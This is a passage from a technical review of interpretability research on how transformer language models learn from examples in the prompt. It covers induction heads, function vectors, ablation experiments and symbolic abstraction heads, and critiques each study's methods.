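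Song and colleagues also varied how many different segments could be repeated in training. When they reduced this pool from 1,000 segments to 750, the model needed more steps to learn the rule. Below about 740, it failed to generalise within 20,000 steps. The model learned slowly from pools just above this threshold, so the threshold may partly reflect the 20,000-step limit. With small pools, the model memorised the segments instead of learning the rule. On unfamiliar sequences, the memorising model's heads attended at fixed distances, regardless of where the repeated segment was. *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, a theoretical paper from 2025, shows that a similar positional shortcut arises when training data has too little variety.

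### How the two layers align

To find out what changed near step 2,000, Song and colleagues tracked how well the first layer's OV circuit matched the second layer's QK circuit. Their diagonal score uses the product from the match score above, $M = W_{QK}W_{OV}$:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean of the diagonal entries of } M - \text{mean of all entries of } M}{\text{standard deviation of all entries of } M}$$

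If $M$ is roughly a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix plus noise, the term $x_i^\top M x_{j-1}$ is roughly $\lambda\, x_i^\top x_{j-1}$. This is large when the two vectors are similar, as they are for copies of the same token. A high diagonal score therefore means the second head attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. In this 64-dimensional model, the score is close to 0 for random matrices and about 7.9 for an exact multiple of the identity.

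The subspace-matching score compares the directions that each circuit uses most. Let the columns of $U$ be the ten directions from which $W_{QK}$ reads most strongly, and the columns of $V$ the ten to which $W_{OV}$ writes most strongly. The score is

$$\operatorname{sim} = \sigma_{\max}(U^\top V)$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. It equals the highest cosine similarity between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. A score of 1 requires only one shared direction, and two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space already score about 0.7. Song and colleagues got similar results with an average over all ten directions, which is a stricter measure.

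Both scores jumped at the same time as out-of-distribution accuracy. After the jump, the first head attended to the previous token even in completely random sequences, and the second layer matched tokens by identity. The position shift and the token match form an induction circuit, and neither depends on which tokens usually occur together. The timing is a correlation, but the algebra explains why this alignment would enable copying.

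Song and colleagues did not explain why the alignment appears so suddenly. One possible reason is that the previous-token step forms last but quickly, as it does in the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses the previous-token step alone and derives how much data its transition requires. That theory assumes the model is trained directly to output the preceding token, whereas language models have to learn the step while being trained to predict the next token.

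Different circuits can also produce the same rule. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer model with one head per layer, in which the initial weights determine which of three competing induction circuits dominates. A researcher who measured the alignment of just one pair of layers could miss the circuit in some training runs.

### The common bridge representation hypothesis

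Pretrained models have many previous-token heads and induction heads, spread over many layers. Each pair could communicate through its own private directions. Song and colleagues propose instead that the relevant earlier heads all write their intermediate results into one low-dimensional subspace, from which the relevant later heads all read. They call this the common bridge representation hypothesis. In its ideal form, for every relevant earlier head $j$ and later head $k$,

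$$\mathcal{V} = \operatorname{span}(W_{OV,j}) = \operatorname{span}(W_{QK,k}^\top)$$

The first span contains everything head $j$ can write, and the second contains all the directions head $k$'s keys can read. Song and colleagues expect real models to satisfy the equation only approximately.

The researchers tested the hypothesis in ten models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. In each model, they selected up to ten previous-token heads and ten induction heads that had high diagonal scores with one another. Each prompt contained three copies of a random segment, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted the third.

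In the first test, they shuffled the QK matrices among the induction heads, so that each head used another's. If the heads communicated through private channels, this should disrupt copying. The shuffle reduced the probability of the correct tokens only mildly, whereas substituting QK matrices from heads outside this group reduced it a lot. Shuffling OV matrices among the previous-token heads gave similar results. But the OV test means little in some models. The selection left only one previous-token head in Falcon-7B, so there was nothing to shuffle, and only two in Mistral-7B.

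For the second test, they stacked the induction heads' QK matrices and took the directions from which the stack reads most strongly as an estimate of the bridge. The estimate had 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and about 5% of the residual stream's dimensions in the other models, for example 200 out of 4,096. With $P$ the projection onto this subspace and $I$ the identity matrix, they edited the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores in one of two ways:

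- **Keep:** $W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}P$, so that the head's keys can use only the bridge.
- **Remove:** $W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}(I - P)$, so that they can use everything except the bridge.

Keeping only the bridge subspace lowered accuracy slightly, and removing it lowered accuracy a lot. The removal result alone is weak evidence that the induction heads share directions, because the subspace came from those heads' own matrices and deleting it would disable them whether or not they share anything. Keeping only the bridge shows that a small subspace is enough for copying, but ten heads could also fit into 200 dimensions with 20 separate directions each. The evidence for sharing therefore comes mainly from the shuffling.

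Merullo and colleagues partially tested this by looking for a channel between a previous-token head and an induction head in GPT-2. Both heads are also on Song and colleagues' list. Unlike in the inhibition heads, no single piece of the matrices stood out. This is evidence against a channel of one or two dimensions but is compatible with a 50-dimensional bridge. Copying may need more dimensions because it has to distinguish about 50,000 tokens, while a single direction can encode a choice between two names.

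Both studies treat individual heads as the units that communicate, which may not always be right. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers that must track several independent hidden variables. The models represented the variables in orthogonal subspaces, but they did not need separate attention circuits to update them, as long as the heads' combined output was correct for each variable.

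### Removing induction heads from pretrained models

Song and colleagues next tested whether pretrained models need induction heads for unfamiliar prompts. They used two tasks, each with an ordinary version and a version that uses arbitrary symbols. In the name task, "Then, Anna and Matthew went to the station. Anna gave a basketball to" should continue with "Matthew". The symbol version replaces the names with "&^" and "#$". In the category task, the prompt lists examples such as "baseball is sport, celery is plant, sheep is animal" and ends with "lettuce is". The symbol version replaces each of the three categories with a symbol. Celery becomes "!%", and the model must give the same symbol for lettuce.

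They removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores by setting their attention weights to zero. In Llama 2 7B, this is about 5% of all heads. Accuracy hardly changed on the ordinary prompts but fell substantially on the symbol versions, by much more than when they removed 50 random heads.

Song and colleagues think memorisation probably explains why ordinary prompts are so robust. This is plausible for the category task. A model that has learned that lettuce is a plant can choose among the three categories without the examples, but it can learn that plants are labelled "!%" only from the prompt. The explanation is less convincing for the name task, because no fact from training determines whether Anna gave the basketball to Matthew. The model has to get the name from the prompt in both versions.

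Familiar words don't always protect a model either. Song and colleagues also gave models a list of ordinary words in lower case and had them repeat it in capitals. Accuracy fell as they removed more induction heads, in Pythia models from 36 million to 7 billion parameters. The words were common, but their order was random, so the model could not have memorised the list. (Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy on ordinary school maths problems.)

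A second route for copying could explain the name task. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", a token head attends to "window" and a concept head attends to "ane". To find the two types, the researchers took each head's output on a prompt with a repetition and patched it into a prompt without one. They identified token heads by whether this made the next random token more likely, and concept heads by whether it raised the probability of a word's second token before the model had written the first.

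In Llama 2 7B, ablating token heads made the model fail at copying nonsense, but it could still copy lists of English words and translate them. Ablating concept heads harmed translation but not nonsense copying. With 32 token heads ablated, the model often paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Concept heads also carry meaning independently of language. When Feucht and colleagues patched the concept heads' output from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. The results were similar in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 but less clear in Pythia.

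Song and colleagues selected heads by their attention on random tokens, which favours token heads. With those heads removed, the model could still copy "Matthew" by its meaning, but it probably could not copy "#$", which has no meaning. This second way of copying explains the name task better than memorised facts do, although Feucht and colleagues did not test that task.

The symbol prompts were also harder before any heads were removed. *Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?* (Zhong, 2025) reports that six models initially got every ordinary prompt right. With symbols, their accuracy was 84 to 100% on the name task and 45 to 90% on the category task. Both tasks were multiple choice, so accuracy can hide damage. If removing heads cuts the correct answer's lead from 8 logits to 3, the model is still right, but the same 5-logit drop would turn a lead of 3 into an error. The random-head control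 shows that induction heads matter more than other heads for the symbol prompts, but showing that induction heads matter less for ordinary prompts than for symbol prompts would require comparing the logits.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that disabling induction heads can also reduce accuracy on ordinary language tasks. In Llama 3 8B and a 20-billion-parameter model, they ranked all the heads by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. On these tasks, this removed most of the benefit of examples and brought accuracy close to that of prompts without any. The result supports a narrower version of the memorisation explanation, in which the model keeps whatever it can do without examples, which may be nearly all of Song and colleagues' category task.

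Crosbie and Shutova also used tasks that a model can hardly solve without examples. One was to label letter sequences "Foo" if they alternate, like X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. Another was to label word pairs by their categories, such as a fruit with an animal. These are the accuracies of Llama 3 8B with ten examples, where guessing would score 50%:

| Task | Intact model | Top 3% of all heads by prefix matching ablated | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random 3% of all heads ablated |
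|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Nested letters (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

One experiment blocked the induction pattern by stopping the heads from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, leaving the rest of their attention intact. On the letter tasks, this lowered performance nearly as much as removing the heads completely, so most of the drop comes from losing the matching. On the word pairs, it caused little more than half of the drop from removing the heads, so these heads may also do something else that helps with categories.

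When accuracy falls to chance in such tasks, the model may be favouring one answer rather than guessing at random. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) scored sequences with and without a pattern separately in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating one induction head had little effect, but ablating more than three largely stopped the model from detecting patterns. In the letter tasks, removing three heads improved accuracy on sequences without a pattern. A shift towards answering "no pattern" would produce both changes and could leave average accuracy close to 50%.

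## Function vectors and the dispute over which heads drive few-shot learning

When a model continues "France → Paris, Egypt → Cairo, Japan →" with "Tokyo", the answer isn't in the prompt, so an induction head can't have copied it. In 2023, two research groups found at about the same time that a model condenses the task in such a prompt into a single vector. Inserting that vector into a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. This is a second possible explanation of few-shot learning, and researchers have since tried to establish whether it or induction matters more.

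### Extracting a function vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took their vector from the residual stream. They ran a model on a set of examples followed by an unrelated dummy query, such as "plum →", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran the model on a real query with no examples and overwrote the same position with the saved vector. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their normal few-shot accuracy. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10 to 20%.

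Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to individual attention heads. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, keep those it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with that head's average from step 1.
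4. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
5. Repeat for every head, select the heads with the largest average rise, and add up their average outputs.

Suppose the task is to give opposites and the query is "big". The shuffled prompt contains pairs like "hot → short" and "tall → late", and the model gives "small" a probability of 0.05. With one head's average patched in, the probability is 0.30, so the head's effect on this prompt is 0.25. If its effects on three other prompts are 0.15, 0.05 and −0.05, its average over the four is 0.10. In symbols, the effect of head $a$ on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with right answer $y$ is

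$$P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

where $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the head's average output for task $t$. The average of this effect over prompts and tasks is the head's FV score, and the heads with the highest scores are the FV heads. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs over this set of heads, $\mathcal{A}$:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

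In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues used the top ten heads. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 they used 100 out of 5,120. They tested each vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. These are average accuracies on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten normal examples:

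| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples and vector | No examples | No examples and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

On 34 further tasks with no examples in the prompt, the vectors brought GPT-J to 46% accuracy and Llama 2 to 74%. Selecting heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream, accuracy without examples was only 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues had more success with the whole stream, perhaps because they replaced it rather than adding to it and chose the best layer for each model.

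Researchers can also apply both methods to units smaller than a whole task. For example, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate function vector from every prompt to study what each example contributes.

### Carrying a task and copying a token

An induction head that attends to "Paris" makes "Paris" more likely. FV heads also attend mostly to the answers in the examples, so a plot of their attention can look much the same, although not all of them show the induction pattern on other repeated text. However, FV heads output a relation between words rather than a particular answer. For example, a single vector for opposites makes GPT-J continue "big" with "small" and "hot" with "cold". The vector is an average over prompts with many different answers, so it can't be carrying any one of them. FV heads also differ from concept induction heads, which Feucht and colleagues describe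 as carrying the meaning of a particular word in the prompt.

Hendel and colleagues tested how strongly the vector can determine the task by giving a model examples of one task and the vector of another. In one case, the examples showed verbs changed to the past tense, and the vector came from prompts showing verbs changed to "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples showed the task of picking the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. The model mostly followed the vector even though the examples were still in the prompt and later layers could have attended to them.

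The vector seems to trigger computations in later layers, which turn "big" into "small". Todd and colleagues found that adding it in early and middle layers worked, but adding it in late layers had much less effect. If the vector simply raised the logits of suitable words, adding it just before the output should work too.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this directly in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One task was to complete a three-item pattern in which the last item repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time, and adding a function vector raised this to 86%. When nine later heads that retrieve the answer token were ablated, accuracy with the same vector was only 13%. In this task, the vector supplied the rule and other heads had to retrieve the token, so copying a token and representing the task can be parts of one computation.

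Some vectors can be decoded into words related to their task. When Hendel and colleagues converted vectors into scores over the vocabulary, the top ten words for French-to-English translation included "English" and "equivalent", and those for capitals included "capital" and "cities". None of these words had been in the prompts. Function vectors contain more than a list of favoured words, however, because Todd and colleagues found that rebuilding them from the output words they encode was not enough to reproduce their effect.

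### Vectors that depend on the format

A fully abstract representation of "opposite" would be the same however the question was asked. Early evidence pointed in that direction. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts in one template and added them to prompts in 20 others, which used different labels and separators. On prompts without examples, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 40% with the vectors and 6% without them. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. With it, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word in 68% of cases, up from 0.3%.

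All those templates still asked for a free-form answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) varied the format more, using open questions in English and in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. It tested seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity near zero) between open and multiple-choice questions. In the largest Llama model, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

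One test prompt shows pairs of opposites, then translations from English to French, and ends with "salty". Without the function vector for opposites, the 70-billion-parameter Llama favours the French translation and gives "sweet" a probability of 2%. The vector raises that probability by 56 percentage points if it is extracted from open-ended English questions. If it is extracted from French prompts, it favours the beginnings of French words for "sweet". If it is extracted from multiple-choice prompts, it mainly raises the probability of an opening bracket, the token that began answers in that format.

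Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that gave similar outputs for prompts involving the same relation, regardless of format. Summing these heads' outputs gave "concept vectors", which raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points from all three sources. In all four models, the ten heads with the most consistent outputs and the ten with the highest FV scores shared at most one head. But concept vectors were usually weaker when the formats matched, and they had very little effect on prompts without examples.

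So the models contain representations of a relation that are fairly independent of format, but other representations have a larger effect on few-shot answers. Patching from one format into another still identified the same FV heads. The same heads can therefore write different vectors for different formats, and a function vector is better understood as instructions for a task in a certain format than as the model's concept of the relation.

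### A "+1" function from several heads

Most tasks in these studies need a single step, such as going from a country to its capital. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a two-step task. Given "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", a model should answer 7, which requires adding as usual and then adding 1. Six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters could do this to some extent, and all improved with more examples. The right answer never appeared among the examples in that evaluation, so the models could not have copied it.

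In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Ye and colleagues traced the extra step to three groups of heads. Their explanation is as follows:

1. At "1+1=", early layers prepare the ordinary answer, 2. The prompt then continues with 3. At this 3, previous-token heads attend back to "=", which brings the expected answer and the actual answer together.
2. At the final "=", six "function induction heads" attend to the answers in the examples and write the shift between expected and actual answers into the residual stream.
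3. Heads in the last two layers combine the shift with the ordinary sum, 6, to give 7.

This resembles an induction circuit, since previous-token heads prepare information that later heads retrieve. However, the later heads retrieve a change to make to a number, whereas an ordinary induction head would retrieve the number itself.

With 16 examples, the intact model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. The researchers then replaced the six heads' outputs with those from ordinary addition. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. The six heads are therefore necessary for the extra step but not for addition.

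To test each head, Ye and colleagues added its output to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which a model would normally continue with 3. One head made the number one above the input more likely, and another did the same for all the larger digits. Two weaker heads outside the original six made the input and the number just below it less likely. Adding the outputs of nine heads together produced a clean "+1", which none of these heads did alone.

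The six heads also contributed to other tasks that involve a shift, such as moving every multiple-choice answer along by one letter or encoding letters with a Caesar cipher. Addition in base 8 showed the limits of this mechanism. The ordinary base-10 answer is sometimes right, as in 60 + 16 = 76, but sometimes one or both digits must change. When both had to change, the model changed both in only 16 of 100 cases. The model had learned a shift from the examples, but mostly not when to apply it.

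In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads were in layers 29 to 31, whereas Todd and colleagues' FV heads were all before layer 20, so the two sets did not overlap. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction heads are a late-layer version of the same mechanism for tasks whose last step comes late. If so, a list of FV heads from one-step tasks will omit heads that do similar work elsewhere in the model. This matters for any experiment that ablates "the FV heads" as one fixed set.

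### The case against induction heads as the main cause

The view that induction heads drive few-shot learning grew out of the 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, which measured token-loss difference and ablated heads only in small models. To get from there to few-shot learning in large models, one has to accept four premises:

- Induction heads are a major cause of token-loss difference.
- Token-loss difference is a good guide to few-shot accuracy.
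- Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores shows what copying contributes, and not what some other function of the same heads contributes.
- Small models and large models learn from examples in the same way.

Yin and Steinhardt tested these premises in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score and an FV score. They classified the top 2% by each score as induction heads and FV heads respectively, or about 20 of each in a model with 1,024 heads.

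FV heads and induction heads were mostly distinct. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But in most models the typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high in FV score. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that carry task information, particularly when many heads are ablated.

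To deal with this overlap, they skipped any head in the top 2% by FV score when ablating induction heads and took the next on the list. They did the reverse when ablating FV heads. For example, if heads A, B, C and D have the four highest induction scores and C is also an FV head, ablating three induction heads removes A, B and D.

The researchers ablated 1 to 20% of a model's heads at a time, replacing each head's output with its average over the task data. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads. To avoid testing the FV heads on the tasks used to select them, they computed FV scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others. Of those 19, eleven came from Todd and colleagues' collection, four were variations on tasks from it, and four required the model to track which items in the prompt belong together. They measured token-loss difference on 10,000 ordinary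 texts.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. Removing FV heads lowered it even more, especially in larger models. With exclusion, removing induction heads had about the same effect as removing random heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters, while removing FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Replacing the outputs with zeros or with other heads' outputs, instead of averages, led to the same conclusion.

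Token-loss difference gave almost the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either group had little more effect than removing random heads. This supports the premise that induction heads contribute to token-loss difference but undermines using that measure to draw conclusions about few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason earlier studies reached a different conclusion.

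The studies also disagree because the two groups of heads overlap. Crosbie and Shutova removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores without excluding FV heads. Model size also contributes to the disagreement. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, ablating either group had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy, and the gap between the two effects grew with scale. FV scores did not rise steadily with model size, so higher individual scores alone do not explain why ablation has a larger effect in bigger models.

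The design favours FV heads. They were selected for their effect on prompts with ten examples, the same kind of prompt used in the test, while induction heads were selected only by where they attend in random text. Some advantage for FV heads is therefore expected, even on new tasks. The more informative result is that induction heads without high FV scores mattered no more than random heads, because the selection method did not guarantee this.

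Excluding a head that both copies and carries a task from the induction group is also a problem, because it assumes that the head's contribution to accuracy comes from the task information. Crosbie and Shutova avoided this assumption by blocking only the induction pattern. This hurt performance on their letter tasks, which suggests that induction matters a lot when a task consists of spotting repetition, even in a fairly large model. Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion is most secure for tasks like those they tested, which mainly require inferring a relation between words.

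FV heads may not be a uniform group either. In three Pythia models, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates heads sensitive to the examples' answers into writers, which support the task, and cancellers, which work against it. Ranking heads only by how much they raise the right answer's probability would tend to find the writers and miss the cancellers.

### FV heads that begin as induction heads

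The overlap between the two groups may arise during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots of each Pythia model. Strong induction heads appeared by about step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and continued to strengthen until the end of training. Many heads that became strong FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction.

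Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some function vector (FV) heads lose their high induction scores during training. Induction may be an early version of the FV mechanism, and these heads may abandon it once the more effective FV mechanism develops. Alternatively, they may keep their induction function and add others, so that their attention becomes more varied and their induction score falls. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first explanation because removing FV heads with low induction scores is enough to damage few-shot accuracy, but this explanation does not account for FV heads that never had a high induction score.

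Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, long before strong FV heads did. Induction may therefore contribute to the first gains even if other heads matter more later. But the data include only eight snapshots, so they do not rule out weaker or briefly active FV heads in between.

If FV heads needed induction heads to form first, a model with little training in copying should struggle to develop FV heads. Sahin and colleagues trained such a model, and FV heads still formed. Ablating them still harmed tasks whose answers were not in the prompt.

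A control run suggests that this model copied poorly because of which tokens its training left out, not how many. When Sahin and colleagues instead ignored the loss on an equal number of random tokens, the control model copied random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time after 5,000 steps, almost the same as the ordinary model, compared with 13.3% for the model without copying practice. Strong induction heads are therefore unlikely to be a precondition for FV heads, though the weak prefix matching that remained may still have helped.

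### Models that rely more on induction

If FV heads were more important only because of how ordinary models are built, building them differently might reverse the order. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The ordinary model had 36 separate layers and 3 billion parameters. The "grown" model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle four during training until it had 36. Each copy then trained independently. The "looped" model had 28 distinct layers and ran a block of eight of them twice, so each input passed through 36 layers, counting repeats.

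Growing the model multiplied its induction heads. The 12 strongest in the final grown model all descended from four heads in the original four layers, and ten of them came from two of those four. The looped model had strong induction heads in the same places on both passes through the repeated block.

Kapl and colleagues then repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, including the exclusion of overlapping heads. When they removed a large share of the heads, removing induction heads reduced both few-shot performance and token-loss difference more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Removing FV heads still harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did in all three models, and removing induction heads reduced token-loss difference more. The relative importance of the two head types therefore matched Yin and Steinhardt's findings, but the contribution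 of induction heads depended on how the model was built.

The researchers also removed 9% of the heads and measured how much prediction suffered at each position in a text. Just after the first few tokens, removing FV heads did more harm than removing induction heads, but that harm soon levelled off. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing as the text got longer, presumably because there was more to copy. It eventually exceeded the harm from removing FV heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one.

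The two measures also moved in opposite directions during training, which is a further reason to keep them apart. Few-shot performance improved in all three models, while token-loss difference declined because predictions improved more for early tokens than for late ones.

The grown model was also better at school maths problems, and its lead over the ordinary model widened to about 7 percentage points with eight worked examples. The additional induction heads may not be the cause, because growth changes much else about a model. Each type of model had only one training run at this size, so some of the differences could also be due to chance.

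### Adding practice in copying

Another test is to give a model more practice in copying and see whether it gets better at learning from examples. Sabry and Belz (2025) did this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They inserted snippets into the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed the two types. At the start of training, a snippet preceded a natural text half the time, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of the same size had the same compute budget, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

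The snippets did not consistently improve few-shot results. Models trained with and without them scored about the same on 14 standard benchmarks. On 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the models were comparable at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text was clearly best.

The strength of this evidence about induction depends on model size. In the two smaller models, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers, without any clear benefit for few-shot learning. This supports the paper's argument that a stronger sign of a mechanism does not make the mechanism useful. In the largest model, the natural-text version had the earlier and higher peaks in induction score and the best few-shot results. That comparison can't show that stronger induction heads fail to help, because the snippets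 did not produce stronger heads. At every size, the models trained with snippets were also somewhat worse at predicting natural text, and having seen less of it may have limited their performance.

Sabry and Belz also removed the highest-scoring induction head in each layer. For the models with 1 billion parameters, this changed the average score on the 19 tasks as follows, relative to each model's own score before ablation:

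| Training text | Top induction head in each layer removed | Same number of random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| Snippets repeated in order | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| Snippets repeated in reverse | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| Both kinds of snippet | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The top row does not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because Sabry and Belz did not exclude FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads had an effect before they excluded FV heads. After they excluded them, removing induction heads from models of about this size or larger did little more than removing random heads. Many of the 19 tasks involve capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, for which copying is useful. The table therefore can't show how much of the drop was due to copying. Small differences in the table also mean little, since removing random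 heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%.

The models trained with snippets lost less performance when Sabry and Belz removed their top induction heads. Early training on copying may have created several heads that can replace one another, so no single head was essential. Testing this would require snapshots from earlier in training, which the study did not analyse.

### The contribution of feedforward layers

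All these comparisons are between groups of heads and leave out the feedforward layers, which hold most of a typical transformer's weights. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, included them in a simple copying test on eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. In three of the models, removing the strongest induction head harmed copying significantly more than removing a random head, but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feedforward block in the same layer harmed copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, removing the block lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head.

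The comparison is uneven because the feedforward block is a whole component of the layer, whereas the head is one of eight. Saldaña Ulloa also used zero ablation, which risks disrupting the model more generally. The result does show that a large drop after removing a head is not evidence that attention is mainly responsible for the behavior. It does not show that feedforward layers find the token to copy, which they could not do by themselves because they never move information between positions.

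The same caution applies to FV heads. Todd and colleagues searched only among attention heads, because these carry information from the examples to the query. They found that the vector must be added well before the last layers, which leaves much of the computation to the rest of the model. FV heads can convey that the task is to name capitals, but some later component still has to supply "Tokyo", and feedforward layers probably store that knowledge.

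## Heads that work on abstract roles instead of particular words

Suppose a model has to continue this prompt, which consists of arbitrary fragments of English words:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

Each complete line has the pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, so the next token should be "ks". An ordinary induction head can't find it, because the current token is "^" and the tokens that followed "^" earlier are "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe". Matching two tokens doesn't help, because "ixe ^" has not occurred before, and the fragments have no meaning to connect them. If the examples had the pattern ABB, the next token after the same last line should be "ixe" instead. The model therefore has to work out from the examples which item to repeat.

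Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose that language models use three groups of attention heads to work on abstract roles instead of particular words. They chose the task partly because psychologists had used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

### Three stages

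A token's role is the part it plays in the pattern. In the prompt above, "iac", "ptest" and "ks" have role A, and "ilege", "yi" and "ixe" have role B.

Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare an item with earlier items in the same example and write the item's role. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac" because the tokens match. Unlike a copying head, which would carry over the earlier token's identity, it carries over only that token's place in the example, so it writes the same thing for "iac" and "ptest".

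Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, attend from the last position of the prompt to the third item of each example and use the roles encoded there to predict the role of the next token. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn the predicted role back into a token by finding the item with that role in the unfinished line.

| Stage | Position where the head writes | Attends to | Writes |
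|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Second "iac", second "ptest" | First "iac", first "ptest" | Role A |
| Symbolic induction | Final "^" | Second "iac", second "ptest" | The next token has role A |
| Retrieval | Final "^" | "ks" | "ks" |

For the last step to work, the model must already have marked "ks" as A and "ixe" as B. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds a role label to the residual stream at each token. Earlier research found such labels linking people to their attributes, but Yang and colleagues did not test for them here.

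### Separating a token from its role

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 completed 95% of these patterns correctly after two examples. To find the heads responsible, Yang and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts. In one type of pair, the answer is the same but its role differs. In the other, the rule is the same but the answer differs. With the separators left out, the pairs look like this:

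| Test | Original prompt | Prompt that supplies the patch | Answer if the patch carries a role | Answer if it carries a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe → ks | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks → ks | ixe | ks |
| Token | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe → ks | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks → ixe | ks | ixe |

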